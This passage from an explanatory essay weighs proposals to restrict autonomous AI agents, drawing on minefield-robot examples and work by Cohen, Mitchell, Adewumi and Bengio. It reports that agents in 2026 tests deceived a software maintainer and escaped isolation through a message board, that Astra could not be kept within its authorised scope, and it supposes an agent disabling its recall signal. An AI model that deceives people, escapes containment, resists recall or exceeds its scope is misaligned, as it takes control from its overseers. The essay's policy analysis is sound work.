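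Cohen and colleagues argue that testing such an agent is either dangerous or uninformative. Suppose testers want to know whether an advanced version of the minefield robot would permanently disable its recall signal. If they give it a real opportunity, they may lose control of it. If the opportunity is fake and the robot can tell, its good behaviour shows little about what it would do with a real one. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

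The tests of 2026 ran into problems with both real and simulated settings. In July, AISI gave agents real internet access, and one tried to deceive a real software maintainer. AISI tested Astra in a simulation, which harmed nobody, but it couldn't be sure Astra believed the simulation was real.

The simulation still found a great deal of bad behaviour, which is worth knowing even from a model that doubted its surroundings were real. Cohen and colleagues' argument is strongest against trusting a pass. It also applies only to systems capable enough to see through a test and to do serious harm if the test gives them a real opportunity. Staged testing can work on less capable systems, though testers would have to recognise the threshold before reaching it.

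Margaret Mitchell and colleagues reach a broader conclusion in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025). They argue that risks to people increase as users hand over more control, and they oppose developing systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints people have defined. One of their examples is from 1980, when American warning computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People checked other warning systems and found no attack. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of the response, but it doesn't show that freedom over goals is the particular danger, because the computers' error was about whether missiles were coming.

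Adewumi and colleagues oppose systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight. They give twelve arguments and answer six counterarguments. Their position would still allow a good deal of goal-setting if a responsible person were really overseeing it. That may be the hardest part to check, because people may give approval without thinking.

In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions, with an estimate of its uncertainty, but it would have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. It could tell an officer that an object has a 97% chance of being a mine, or that clearing the northern lane first carries a 2% risk of injury, and the officer would choose what to do. It could also check an ordinary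 agent's actions and block any whose estimated risk was too high. LawZero, which Bengio founded, is trying to build a Scientist AI.

### Costs, enforcement and the line

Withholding freedom also harms people. Suppose a district has 300 mined fields, and each uncleared field injures one person every ten years on average. If robots must wait for approvals, they clear 100 fields a year, so a field stays uncleared for a year and a half on average, and about 45 people are injured before the work is finished. Without the waits, they clear 150 fields a year, and about 30 people are injured. Requiring approvals therefore leads to 15 more injuries from mines. It would still be the right choice if the freer robots' own mistakes injured more than 15 people, or more than one for every twenty fields.

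An army could test that. If 60 independent fields were cleared without an injury, the 3/n rule would put the injury rate below about one in twenty fields. Staged trust suits this case because the harms on both sides are similar and nobody permanently loses control of the robot. It conflicts less than it seems to with the approach of Cohen and colleagues, who are worried about systems whose first serious failure might be irreversible. No number of cleared fields is evidence about that risk.

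The benefits also make a ban hard to maintain. In "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act will tend to outcompete systems that only advise, partly because acting lets them gather useful information. A company that kept a person involved in every decision would be slower than a rival that didn't. Anyone could also turn Bengio's question-answerer into a system that acts by writing a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer.

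Enforcement might be practical for the largest systems, which need enormous data centres that governments can find. This is presumably why Cohen and colleagues want controls on resources as well as on finished agents. Enforcement is much harder once anyone can download a capable model, because adding the software that turns it into an agent takes little computing power and leaves nothing for an inspector to see. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that careful development of fully autonomous agents may be justified in closed environments, where their actions can't affect the outside world. But developers can misjudge how isolated their agents are, as OpenAI did when it thought it had isolated its agents from one another and they then found the message board.

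The proposals also disagree on what to forbid. Cohen and colleagues would restrict capable long-term planners, Mitchell and colleagues would draw the line at unconstrained code, and Adewumi and colleagues are most concerned about objectives without oversight. A ban on executive autonomy as the IDA defines it would go further than any of these proposals and outlaw even a robot that decides to clear the northern lane first.

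A more useful rule might let systems choose sub-goals but not change their limits or their mission. For the minefield robot, engineers could enforce much of this with a boundary, a wrapper and an approval code for the disarming tool. A language-model agent receives many of its limits as written instructions, and has to work out what they cover. OpenAI couldn't get GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its authorised scope reliably enough to release it.
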